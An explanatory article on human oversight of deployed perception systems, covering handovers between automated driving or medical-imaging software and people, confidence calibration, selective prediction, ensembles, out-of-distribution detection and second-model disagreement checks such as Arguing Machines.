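# Human-in-the-loop oversight of deployed perception systems: when and how a system should hand control back to a person

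## What does it mean for a perception system to hand control back?

A perception system is software that turns signals from cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) or medical scanners into judgements about the world, such as that a pedestrian is ahead or that a scan shows bleeding. A machine or a clinician then acts on those judgements. Some will be wrong, so the organisations that run these systems often keep a person in the loop who can take over a decision, or the driving of a vehicle, when the software is likely to fail. Passing the decision or control from the machine to the person is called a handover.

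Modern perception systems rely on machine learning, in which a model learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that no other method will do for some tasks, such as finding pedestrians in ordinary camera images. But nobody can state exactly the conditions in which such a model works, and no test programme can cover every scene it will meet on the road.

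Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a school bus that has stopped to let children board, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US transport safety investigators' preliminary report on a driverless Waymo car that passed such a bus in January 2026. The car's cameras deliver only pixels, which the primary model (the perception model whose output the machine acts on) has to turn into a short description: school bus, stopped, signals on. The planning software then applies its rule for that situation and brakes.

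Now suppose that low sun washes out the lamps and the model outputs "school bus, stopped, signals off". The planning software applies its rule for a parked vehicle and steers past. The brakes work and the rule is correct. The car drives past boarding children only because the model described the signals as "off".

An ordinary safety check may not help here. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors check a machine's decisions for hazards but often don't check its description of the surroundings. Such a monitor would pass the decision to drive on, since that is the right thing to do beside a bus with its signals off. If nothing else in the car detects the mistake, it is a silent failure, an error that the system neither detects nor announces.

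### The steps of oversight in use

Oversight of a working system runs through six steps, which the bus can illustrate.

1. Observe. Software, a person or both watch the sensor data, the model's output and the behaviour of the car.
2. Trigger. Some measured condition crosses a limit that the designers set beforehand. Perhaps the model's confidence in "signals off" drops, or a separate checking model (a second model) gives a different answer.
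3. Ask. The car sounds an alert for the person on board, or sends pictures and a question to somebody elsewhere.
4. Human response. The person takes the wheel, answers the question or lets the machine's judgement stand.
5. Return to automation. The car resumes its normal operation, or stays under human control if the cause has not gone away.
6. Record. The car saves the sensor data, the model's output, the reason for the alarm and what the person did.

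The industry uses the word "trigger". AVSC (2023), a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, applies it to conditions beyond an automated system's design capabilities, on which a driverless vehicle can request help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight in general as a control loop in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the result. Their loop begins with a person, while the six steps above begin with whatever does the watching, which in a driverless car is mostly software.

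Gaube and colleagues distinguish between two situations. In the first, a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the edge of its competence. In the second, the person has to spot a bad output unaided and decide whether to override it. A person who waits for an alarm can handle the first situation but may not be able to handle the second.

The person must also be able to exercise independent judgement. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some systems leave no room for this and include a person merely to approve a decision that the software has already computed. If a screen showed a "proceed" button but not the stop arms, the system would be handing over control in form only.

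Everything up to the return to automation happens online, while the outcome can still change. Engineers also use the record later, offline, when they collect the saved cases, work out the right answers, and retrain the model on them. Gaube and colleagues call the online work real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report, and the offline work systemic oversight, as when a system designer watches the model drift over many cases and eventually retrains it. (Manheim and Homewood would call the radiologist's correction "control" and keep "oversight" mostly for review after the fact and for governance.) Retraining may spare the next car the mistake with the washed-out lamps, but it can't help the car that is now fifty metres from the bus.

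### Who holds control

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the familiar levels of driving automation, avoids the everyday use of "control" because the word has several technical and legal meanings. For example, a driver whose car is steering itself might be said to lack control, but can still overrule the car at any moment. So it helps to state, for each human role, who does the driving and who has final authority.

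The levels depend on the driving task and the fallback. The driving task consists of steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears there and planning manoeuvres. The fallback is needed when the system breaks down or leaves its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for). Someone or something must then either keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

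At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly. SAE International states that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, which the driver has to handle. Before a handover, the driver and the system share the driving, and the driver has final authority. Afterwards, the driver does all of it. A handover can happen without an alarm, so if the car fails to slow for a bus, the driver should already be looking at the bus.

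At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its design domain. The driver may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to take over driving. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it all day. After a request, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds, and then the driver either drives or brings the car to a stop. Some Level 3 cars can stop safely by themselves in some circumstances, but the level does not guarantee that they can do so in all circumstances.

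An SAE International level expresses what the designers intend rather than how people behave. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still counts as the person responsible for the fallback. This is sensible enough for classification, but it means that a level number is no evidence that a handover will work. Regulators have begun to ask for more. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software vendor AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a fallback driver must verify that the driver is ready before it transfers control, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state if the driver does not respond.

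Level 3 is also rare, and becoming rarer in the cars that pioneered it. BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series this year, and Mercedes-Benz is expected to do much the same with the S-Class and EQS, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The systems are expensive, buyers get little use out of them, and the manufacturer is liable while they are on. Advanced Level 2 systems, which leave responsibility with the driver, are spreading faster. So for private cars, the supervising driver is currently the most important role.

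At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, so nobody on board has to respond, and a driverless taxi may have nobody on board. A remote assistant may still give the vehicle information or advice while it drives itself. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car that it can proceed. The assistant makes only that one judgement, and the system remains responsible for the driving throughout. Remote driving, in which someone elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates, is a different activity. European usage makes the same distinction. DGITM (2024), a French government paper, quotes a regulation under which the remote operator "shall not drive" the vehicle.

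Remote assistants are not expected to notice a danger and step in, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Their role therefore depends heavily on the trigger. If the car misreads the bus and no trigger fires, the car sends no question, and even the best-trained assistant never sees the picture. AVSC (2026), published in August, sets out a common baseline for training, qualifying and assessing these workers.

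In settings other than driving, handing control back can mean passing a single case to a human expert, which is called deferral. Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability. If a hospital lets the software decide the clear scans and refer the doubtful ones to a radiologist, each referral is a deferral. The radiologist's reading then replaces the model's for that scan, and the other scans are unaffected.

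| Human role | Before the handover | What starts it | After the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | System steers and regulates speed; driver watches the road and has the last word | The driver notices a problem, or the system switches off | Driver does all the driving |
| Driver on call (Level 3) | System does all the driving | A takeover request or an obvious fault in the car | Driver drives, or stops the car |
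| Remote assistant (Level 4) | System does all the driving | A request from the vehicle | System still drives, using the assistant's answer |
| Expert with referred cases | The model's reading would stand | A rule for doubtful cases | The expert's reading stands |

### False alarms and missed failures

In three of these roles, the person usually waits for a trigger. The trigger may fire when the primary model is right, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire when the model is wrong, which is a missed failure.

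Suppose the car computes a suspicion score for each judgement, and an alarm goes off whenever the score exceeds a limit. If the designers lower the limit, all the old alarms still go off, along with new ones for both errors and correct judgements, so the system misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Raising the limit does the reverse. In an invented example, the model misreads 10 of 1,000 buses. With a high limit, the alarm catches 6 of the 10 errors and also goes off for 20 of the 990 buses that the model read correctly. With a low limit, it catches 9 errors and goes off for 150 of the correctly read buses. The lower limit catches three more errors but adds 130 false alarms, and the share of alarms that point to a real error drops from 23% to under 6%.

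Ferreira and colleagues describe a physical version of the same problem. A factory robot can avoid people with a simple rule that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. On a public road, the laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian, who requires the car to stop, from a moving vehicle, which requires it only to slow a little. A car that stopped for everything it sensed would miss very little but would be nearly useless as transport.

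The trade-off holds for a given signal, but a signal that better separates right judgements from wrong ones can reduce both kinds of error at once. The same reasoning applies to human monitoring, which Gaube and colleagues also treat as signal detection. In their account, overseers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. They can fail because a cue never reaches them, or because they overlook or misinterpret it.

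### What a useful handover needs

A handover helps only if someone or something notices the failure early enough and the person then does better than the machine would have.

Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and the silent failure at the school bus shows why. A supervising driver can in principle catch an error that no software has flagged, but Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to watching passively for long periods.

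How early a system must hand back control depends on the setting. At 35 miles an hour a car covers about 16 metres a second, so an alarm 50 metres from the bus leaves the person roughly three seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake. A driverless car that has already stopped can usually wait for an answer. A CT scan can often wait longer, although one with a suspected haemorrhage cannot wait long.

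The last condition is the easiest to take for granted. Human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, as Gaube and colleagues stress, and every false alarm is another chance for that to happen. In the invented example, the low limit led to 9 caught errors and 150 false alarms. If the person responds in time to 8 of the 9 errors and gets 90% of those right, the handovers repair about 7 errors. If the same person wrongly overrules the model in 5% of the false alarms, they add 7 or 8 new errors. Whether the handovers do more harm than good depends on how serious those errors are, since waiting for an empty parked bus is a much smaller mistake than driving past one with children at the door.

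## Can a perception system tell for itself when it is wrong?

The alarm in the bus example needs a suspicion score, and the easiest way to get one is from the primary model itself. Most perception models already give each judgement a number that looks like the probability that the judgement is right. This number is useful, but it is very high for some errors.

### How a model produces a confidence score

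A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list. It first computes a raw score for every label, and a formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If z_j is the raw score for label j, its probability is

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose the bus model computes 3 for "signals off", 1 for "signals on" and 0 for "not a school bus". Softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model outputs "signals off", and its confidence is the largest of the three numbers, 0.84, which researchers call the maximum class probability.

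Softmax does not check the classifier's answer against what is in the street. Ferreira and colleagues point out that it only normalises the raw scores and often makes them look too certain. It also compares only the labels on the classifier's list. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that has learned only to separate cars from trucks. It may label a dog "truck" with high confidence because the dog shares a feature that separates trucks from cars.

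The bus is a harder case because the right answer is on the list. Washed-out lamps look much like lamps that are off, so even a well-trained model may give "signals off" a high score. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) note in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that bad weather and poor light can also lower a model's confidence in a correct judgement. This can set off a false alarm.

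### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. To check this, testers group its judgements by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 judgements.

| Judgements in group | Average confidence | Right | Success rate | Gap |
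|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.98 | 752 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 27 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the judgements. Here it is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.05. The model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 93.4% and a success rate of 88.4%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in a real ten-class image classifier, which had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 images and got 92.4% of them right.

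In a simple remedy called temperature scaling, engineers divide every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax. They choose T using data with known answers. With T = 2, the confidence in "signals off" falls from 0.84 to 0.63.

This brings confidence closer to actual accuracy on average, but a handover depends on identifying which judgements are wrong. The top group in the table contains 48 of the model's 116 errors. If engineers changed the group's confidence from 0.98 to 0.94, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the 48 errors would still be mixed in with 752 correct judgements. A model that gave every case a confidence of 0.884 would also be calibrated, but its confidence couldn't be used to choose which cases to hand over.

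What a trigger needs is a good ranking, with errors at the bottom. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using three networks of different sizes. It consistently reduced the calibration error but hardly improved the ranking. (With more than two labels it can reorder a few cases, because the runner-up scores also affect the result.)

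### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence reaches a limit and abstains otherwise. The abstentions can then go to a person. Two quantities describe how well this works:

coverage = accepted cases / all cases

selective risk = wrong accepted cases / accepted cases

Imagine ten buses in order of the model's confidence, with three misread. Lowering the limit one bus at a time traces a risk–coverage curve.

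| Confidence of the last bus accepted | Model's judgement of that bus | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.93 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.90 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.84 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.76 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.68 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

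At full coverage the model is wrong 30% of the time. Passing the three least confident cases to a person is worthwhile, because it lowers the risk on the rest to 14%. Between 70% and 30% coverage, however, abstaining more raises the risk, because each further abstention removes a correct judgement and the one error made with 0.97 confidence becomes a larger share of what remains.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, calculated here as the average of the ten risks above, 0.187. A perfect ranking would put all three errors last, keeping the risk at zero up to 70% coverage and lowering the average to 0.065. The difference, 0.122, measures how badly the confidence score orders the cases, separately from how many errors the model makes.

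Selective prediction also works less well when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital system that supplied no training data. The results fell further below the ideal curve as the changes grew, so abstaining no longer isolated the easy cases. A curve measured on one hospital's scans may therefore not hold at another hospital.

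### Ensembles and repeated passes

Engineers can train several networks on the same task, each from different random starting settings, and use the average of their outputs instead of one network's confidence. This group of networks is called an ensemble. Suppose five networks give "signals off" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.30, with "signals on" as the only alternative. The first network's output would pass most confidence limits, but the average of 0.68 would fail many of them.

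The spread of the five outputs helps explain why the average is uncertain. If all five networks had output 0.68, the average would be the same, but the likely explanation would be an ambiguous image. Engineers distinguish the two cases using entropy, which measures how evenly probability is divided among the labels. With two labels, it ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty). Here, the averaged output has an entropy of 0.90 bits, while the five networks' own entropies average 0.64. The 0.26-bit difference comes from disagreement between the networks and would be zero if their outputs were identical.

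Another version needs fewer resources because it uses only one network. Engineers can keep using dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, after training and run the same image through several times. Ferreira and colleagues say this is popular because it is easy to implement, but warn that such approximations tend to be either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

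The evidence for full ensembles is better. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiment, ensembles of five networks improved the ranking more than any other method they tried. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), an older survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, also reports that ensembles have repeatedly performed strongly. An ensemble of five needs roughly five times the computation of a single network, which matters in a car that must process many images a second.

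An ensemble still misses any error that its members share. All five networks may learn from the same photographs and receive the same washed-out image, so they can all wrongly agree on "signals off". A second model with different training or sensors may be more likely to expose such errors. Disagreement also does not reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues observe that plausible models converge as the training data grow, so they disagree less, although the world contains as many unfamiliar things as before.

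### Distance from the training data

Another approach, out-of-distribution detection, measures how much an input differs from the training data, without using the model's answer. The last layers of a network reduce each image to a list of numbers called features. Engineers store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how widely features normally vary in each direction. Another uses the distance to the closest individual training images.

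These measures depend on what the network has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that a random dog had a 53.7% chance of getting a higher distance than a random familiar image. Guessing would give 50%.

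Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss some errors and raise some false alarms. In a set of 1,000 images, 50 might be unusual, showing, say, school buses in heavy snow. A model might read 35 of the unusual images correctly and misread 30 of the ordinary ones. An alarm on every unusual image would then catch 15 of the 45 errors, miss the other 30 and raise 35 false alarms.

Errors on ordinary inputs are common. In *ShiftGuard*, the two most frequent mistakes were labeling dogs as cats (67 images) and cats as dogs (66), though the model had trained on both classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a driving example in which a model fails to learn one traffic sign because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score. The sign is within the model's intended domain, so it need not look unusual. Ferreira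 and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by whether they detect wrong outputs.

An important exception is an object that belongs to no class on the model's list. Every label the model can give it is wrong, so detecting that the object is unfamiliar also detects the error. Confidence scores alone detect such objects poorly. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks with confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of images from known classes. On average, those thresholds also accepted more than 60% of images from outside the known classes.

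Engineers can train a network to be less confident on unusual images, but this can also make it less accurate on them. When Li, Lu and colleagues did this with one network, its accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions fell by more than 10%. That loss matters for a car, because recognizing a bus in snow is better than raising an alarm about the snow.

### Blocked and degraded sensors

Some failures begin before the image reaches the model, such as when a camera has dead pixels, electronic noise or water on its lens. Ferreira and colleagues describe checks that record the normal noise pattern and lighting of a camera's images and flag departures from them. Researchers have used such checks to find water droplets in driving images. In a newer version, a network called an autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image probably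 differs from those it trained on.

Such a check could catch the low sun in the bus example even if the primary model's confidence stayed high, because it can measure glare without knowing the state of the lamps. But it misses every error on a clean image, and Ferreira and colleagues add that the traditional checks are poor at finding new kinds of object. These checks also raise false alarms whenever they detect rain or noise that the model can handle.

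Salvi and colleagues try to reduce those false alarms by learning which conditions lead to errors. Their monitor groups past images by measurable conditions, such as weather, type of street, time of day and contrast, and learns readable rules that connect each group with the model's mistakes. In one example, the rule predicts no error for a clear day on a city street with a contrast of 0.67. An engineer can inspect such a rule more easily than a distance between lists of features. But because the rules only describe conditions, the monitor would miss a single misread bus on a clear day.

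### Do elaborate signals beat plain confidence?

Alternatives to maximum class probability usually don't beat it, or not by much. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared it with 18 established alternatives on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test images were corrupted copies of the photographs, natural images that networks find unusually hard, and artistic renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks. AUROC here is the chance that a score ranks a correct judgement above a wrong one.

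| Signal | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy (another formula on the raw scores) | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's own method) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the first network, both distance measures did worse than guessing. Shin and Kim argue that this is because distances mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the confidence score already reflects. CANARY therefore removes the main directions in which the training features vary, then measures how far the remainder lies from that of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. It combines this distance with the confidence score, giving confidence most of the weight. The combined score matched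 or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions, measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve, adjusted for accuracy.

The gains are small, at most 0.9 percentage points of AUROC in the table, and largest where plain confidence was weakest. The results also come from the method's inventors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot flag a confident error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, as images of washed-out lamps may.

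Other results support this. In *ShiftGuard*, combining feature distance with confidence made error detection worse. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding errors. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under changed conditions, where no single score was best in every case. Ensembles are the main exception so far, but Shin and Kim's table doesn't include them because it covers only methods that work on a single trained network.

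The case for a second signal is stronger when a system must reject both its own errors and objects of unknown kinds. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, mixed ImageNet test images with images from outside its classes and treated accepting any of the latter as an error. Rejecting images by Mahalanobis distance as well as by confidence reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve from 0.098 to 0.077 when the outside images looked very different from the training images. When they looked similar, the area fell only from 0.241 to 0.226.

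Those figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of limits at each level of coverage, chosen with the test answers known. In a separate trial on CIFAR-100, Li, Sha and colleagues set the limits beforehand, using different outsiders from those in the test. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a system for accepting all the correct judgements and nothing else. Two signals together scored 26.0, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 for each alone. The pair scored 31.9 with limits fitted to the test itself. An engineer who doesn't know what strange objects a car will meet should expect a result closer to the one with limits set beforehand.

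### Objects with no confidence score

The models discussed so far always give an answer, but an object detector has to find the objects first and can miss some. It proposes rectangles around possible objects, each with a label and a confidence score, and reports only those with scores above a threshold, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes. If it reports no rectangle around a pedestrian, its output contains no confidence score for that pedestrian. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors that use lidar, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate at all, so confidence alone cannot flag it.

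How often this happens depends on what counts as a candidate. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) traces all 15,215 misses of a drone detector that uses an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. In 67.6% of them, the detector had found the drone but scored it below the reporting limit. In another 21.7%, the rectangle was in the wrong position or the wrong size, and in 8.7% the software had deleted it while removing overlapping rectangles. Only 2.0% had no candidate of any score that overlapped the drone. If road detectors behave similarly, many of the pedestrians they miss leave a weak trace that a monitor could use. But a drone against the sky is a much simpler scene than a street, and lowering the limit would also produce many false detections.

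To catch misses that leave no trace in the output, a monitor has to use other signals, such as the detector's internal activity. It also has to be trained on the right target. Earlier monitors learned to predict a detector's average precision, a summary of its performance on an image, but *LFA* (2026) warns that this average can hide an individual missed object. LFA's monitor instead learns from images labelled as failures if the detector missed even one real object.

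Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose image model and rejects images on which the two don't match. They tested it on people in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. The rate rose because the monitor withheld images in which the detector was more likely to have missed someone, not because it located any of the missing people.

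## What does disagreement with a second model reveal?

Most of the signals described so far require access to the primary model's scores or internal features. A hospital that buys a finished detector, or a driver who buys a car, usually has neither. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019) proposes a check that needs only the primary model's final answers. A second model answers from the same input, and if the two answers differ by more than a set amount, a person decides.

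If one model outputs "signals on" for the school bus and the other outputs "signals off", at least one of them is wrong, however confident they both are. An alarm triggered by disagreement can therefore catch errors that a confidence threshold would let through.

Fridman and colleagues at MIT released a first version of the paper in 2017. They wanted the second model to monitor the first, bringing the driver back into the loop during driving and finding edge cases for training offline. They tested this on photographs and on Tesla's driver assistance. The models are long out of date, but the experiments are simple enough to show which errors disagreement catches.

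### The image experiment

Fridman and colleagues ran two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 as the primary model and VGG-16 as the second, on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. They counted an image as referred to a person whenever the two networks' highest-scoring labels differed. No people took part, and the researchers assumed that the person would always give the right label.

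The networks disagreed on 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the set. In the results below, top-1 error is the share of images whose highest-scoring label is wrong, and top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not among the five highest-scoring labels.

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both networks combined, no person | 24.4% | 7.8% |
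| Person checks 23.3% of images, chosen at random | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Person checks the images on which the networks disagree | 10.7% | 2.8% |

A person who makes no mistakes would reduce the errors whichever images they checked, so the result has to be compared with checking images at random. Checking a random 23.3% of the images would remove about 23.3% of the errors. Checking the images on which the two networks disagreed removed 57.6% of the top-1 errors, about two and a half times as many. Without the person, combining the two networks reduced the top-1 error by only 0.8 percentage points.

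Fridman and colleagues treated ResNet-50 as a black box, so they didn't test what would happen if the person checked the 23.3% of images on which it was least confident. Confidence scores alone are hard to beat for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, so an engineer who can read them should compare the two methods before adding a second network.

According to the published error rates, ResNet-50 was right in about 38% of the disagreements and VGG-16 in about 21%. In the other 41%, both networks were wrong and gave different labels. Always using the same network's label would therefore give the wrong answer in most disagreements. The person also has to look at the image, because a screen that offered only the two labels would leave out the right one in about 41% of disagreements.

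### If the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person mislabels a share h of the referred images. The errors on which the networks agree remain, and the person's own errors come on top:

top-1 error = 10.7% + 23.3% × h

top-5 error = 2.8% + 23.3% × h

| Person's error rate on referred images (h) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.7% | 2.8% |
| 4% | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
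| 25% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 62% | 25.1% | 17.2% |

Without referral, the top-1 error is 25.2% and the top-5 error is 8.0%. Referral therefore stops helping when h reaches about 62% by the top-1 measure, or about 22% by the top-5 measure.

These limits are ResNet-50's error rates on the referred images. Its highest-scoring label was wrong in 62.4% of the disagreements, but the right label was missing from its top five in only 22.2%. So as the primary model becomes more accurate on the cases it refers, the person has to become more accurate too.

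The value of h depends on the images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) analyses tests in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The participants got about 96% of ordinary photographs right but only 75% of silhouettes. Images that confuse two networks are probably harder than average, and ImageNet has 1,000 labels rather than 16, but a reviewer with more time would do better. If h were 25%, as with the silhouettes, referral would still reduce the top-1 error but would increase the top-5 error.

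The number h also combines two kinds of mistake: leaving a wrong answer in place and overruling a right one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) treats these separately and proves that, under its assumptions, a team outperforms both its members only if both kinds of mistake are rare enough. In the ImageNet experiment, the person would have to overrule ResNet-50 in 62% of the disagreements and keep its answer in the other 38%.

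### The steering experiment

In the driving experiment, the primary model was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which used a vision system from the supplier Mobileye. The second model was a neural network that turned video of the road ahead into a steering angle. Fridman and colleagues trained it on 420 hours of data from 16 Teslas, recorded while Autopilot controlled both steering and speed.

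Cars mostly drive straight, so a network trained on all of this video would learn to output angles near zero. Fridman and colleagues therefore limited the number of frames from each one-degree range of steering angles, which left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation. They also subtracted earlier frames from frames a third of a second later, so that moving features such as lane markings stood out. This input format gave the smallest steering error of the five they tried.

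The trigger compares the two steering angles in three steps.

1. Limit both angles to between −10 and 10 degrees and divide them by 10, so that they lie between −1 and 1.
2. Take the difference between them in each video frame and add up the differences over one second, or 30 frames.
3. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The best threshold was 10. If Autopilot steers at 2 degrees for a second while the network outputs 6, the scaled difference is 0.4 in each frame and totals 12 over the second, which sets off the alarm. If the network outputs 5 degrees instead, the total is 9 and the alarm stays off. The threshold is therefore equivalent to a gap of about 3.3 degrees that lasts for the whole second.

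Fridman and colleagues used 6,500 disengagements to test the trigger, some started by the driver and others by Autopilot. They treated each one as a moment that a person handled better than the machine. This assumption is rough, since a driver may switch Autopilot off just to leave the motorway. The method would also count a moment as normal driving if Autopilot steered badly and the driver did nothing.

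The paper describes its headline result, 90.4%, in two ways. According to the abstract, the system could predict 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labelled as challenging. The detailed account, which is the only one that explains how the figure was calculated, describes it as an accuracy. Fridman and colleagues sampled time windows evenly from disengagement periods and from the rest of the driving, then averaged the rates of false alarms and missed disengagements. The lowest average was 9.6%, which gives an accuracy of 90.4%.

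Even as an accuracy, the figure is probably too high. The threshold of 10 is the one that did best on the reported results. Each disengagement period also ran from five seconds before the event to one second after it, when the driver might already have been steering, so some of the measured disagreement may have been between the network and the driver. Disengagements are also much rarer on the road than in an evenly sampled test, so false alarms would make up a far larger share of the alarms there.

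Fridman and colleagues call the second model independently trained, but it learned from steering angles that Autopilot had produced. Autopilot had kept the car in its lane during the training periods, so the second model learned mostly from successful driving. But if Autopilot regularly followed a misleading lane marking and no driver intervened, the second model could learn to follow it too, and no alarm would go off. A disagreement might therefore mean only that Autopilot was steering unusually, which may well be worth an alarm but doesn't show that the steering was wrong.

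Fridman and colleagues also built the system into a Tesla Model S. A small computer ran the network on video from a dashboard camera, and a 23-inch screen above the centre console showed both steering commands. When the disagreement was severe, the screen also displayed a warning. The delay from camera to screen was under 200 milliseconds. During an evening rush-hour drive, the system appeared to warn the driver of several difficult situations. They present this as a proof of concept, and they did not report how many warnings were false or missed or measure whether drivers reacted sooner or better.

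### Later uses of the idea

Radiology is a closer match to the black-box problem because hospitals often use commercial software they can't inspect. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a monitor for software that detects bleeding inside the skull. Five models with different designs each classify the same scan as the commercial product, as either showing bleeding or not. The share that agree with the product can take six values from 0% to 100%, whereas a single second model could only agree or disagree.

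The monitor uses this share to sort the product's findings into three groups: those in which the radiologist can have more, the same or less confidence than before. It therefore doesn't treat disagreement as proof of an error. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* tested the monitor on 2,919 scans and reports that the sorting worked and helped improve overall performance.

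A second model can help detect errors without producing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives one language model's answer to another and measures how probable each word is according to the second model. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, this measure detected wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from text rather than from cameras or scanners.

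### Errors that both models share

*Arguing Machines* claimed in the abstract of an earlier version that disagreement was enough to improve accuracy "arbitrarily", given human supervision. The 2019 version drops that word, and the image experiment shows why it was too strong. Even if the person makes no mistakes, the top-1 error cannot fall below 10.7%, because both networks gave the same wrong label on about 5,350 images. No disagreement threshold can catch these shared errors. The person could correct them only by also checking images on which the networks agreed, and the second model doesn't help choose which of those to check.

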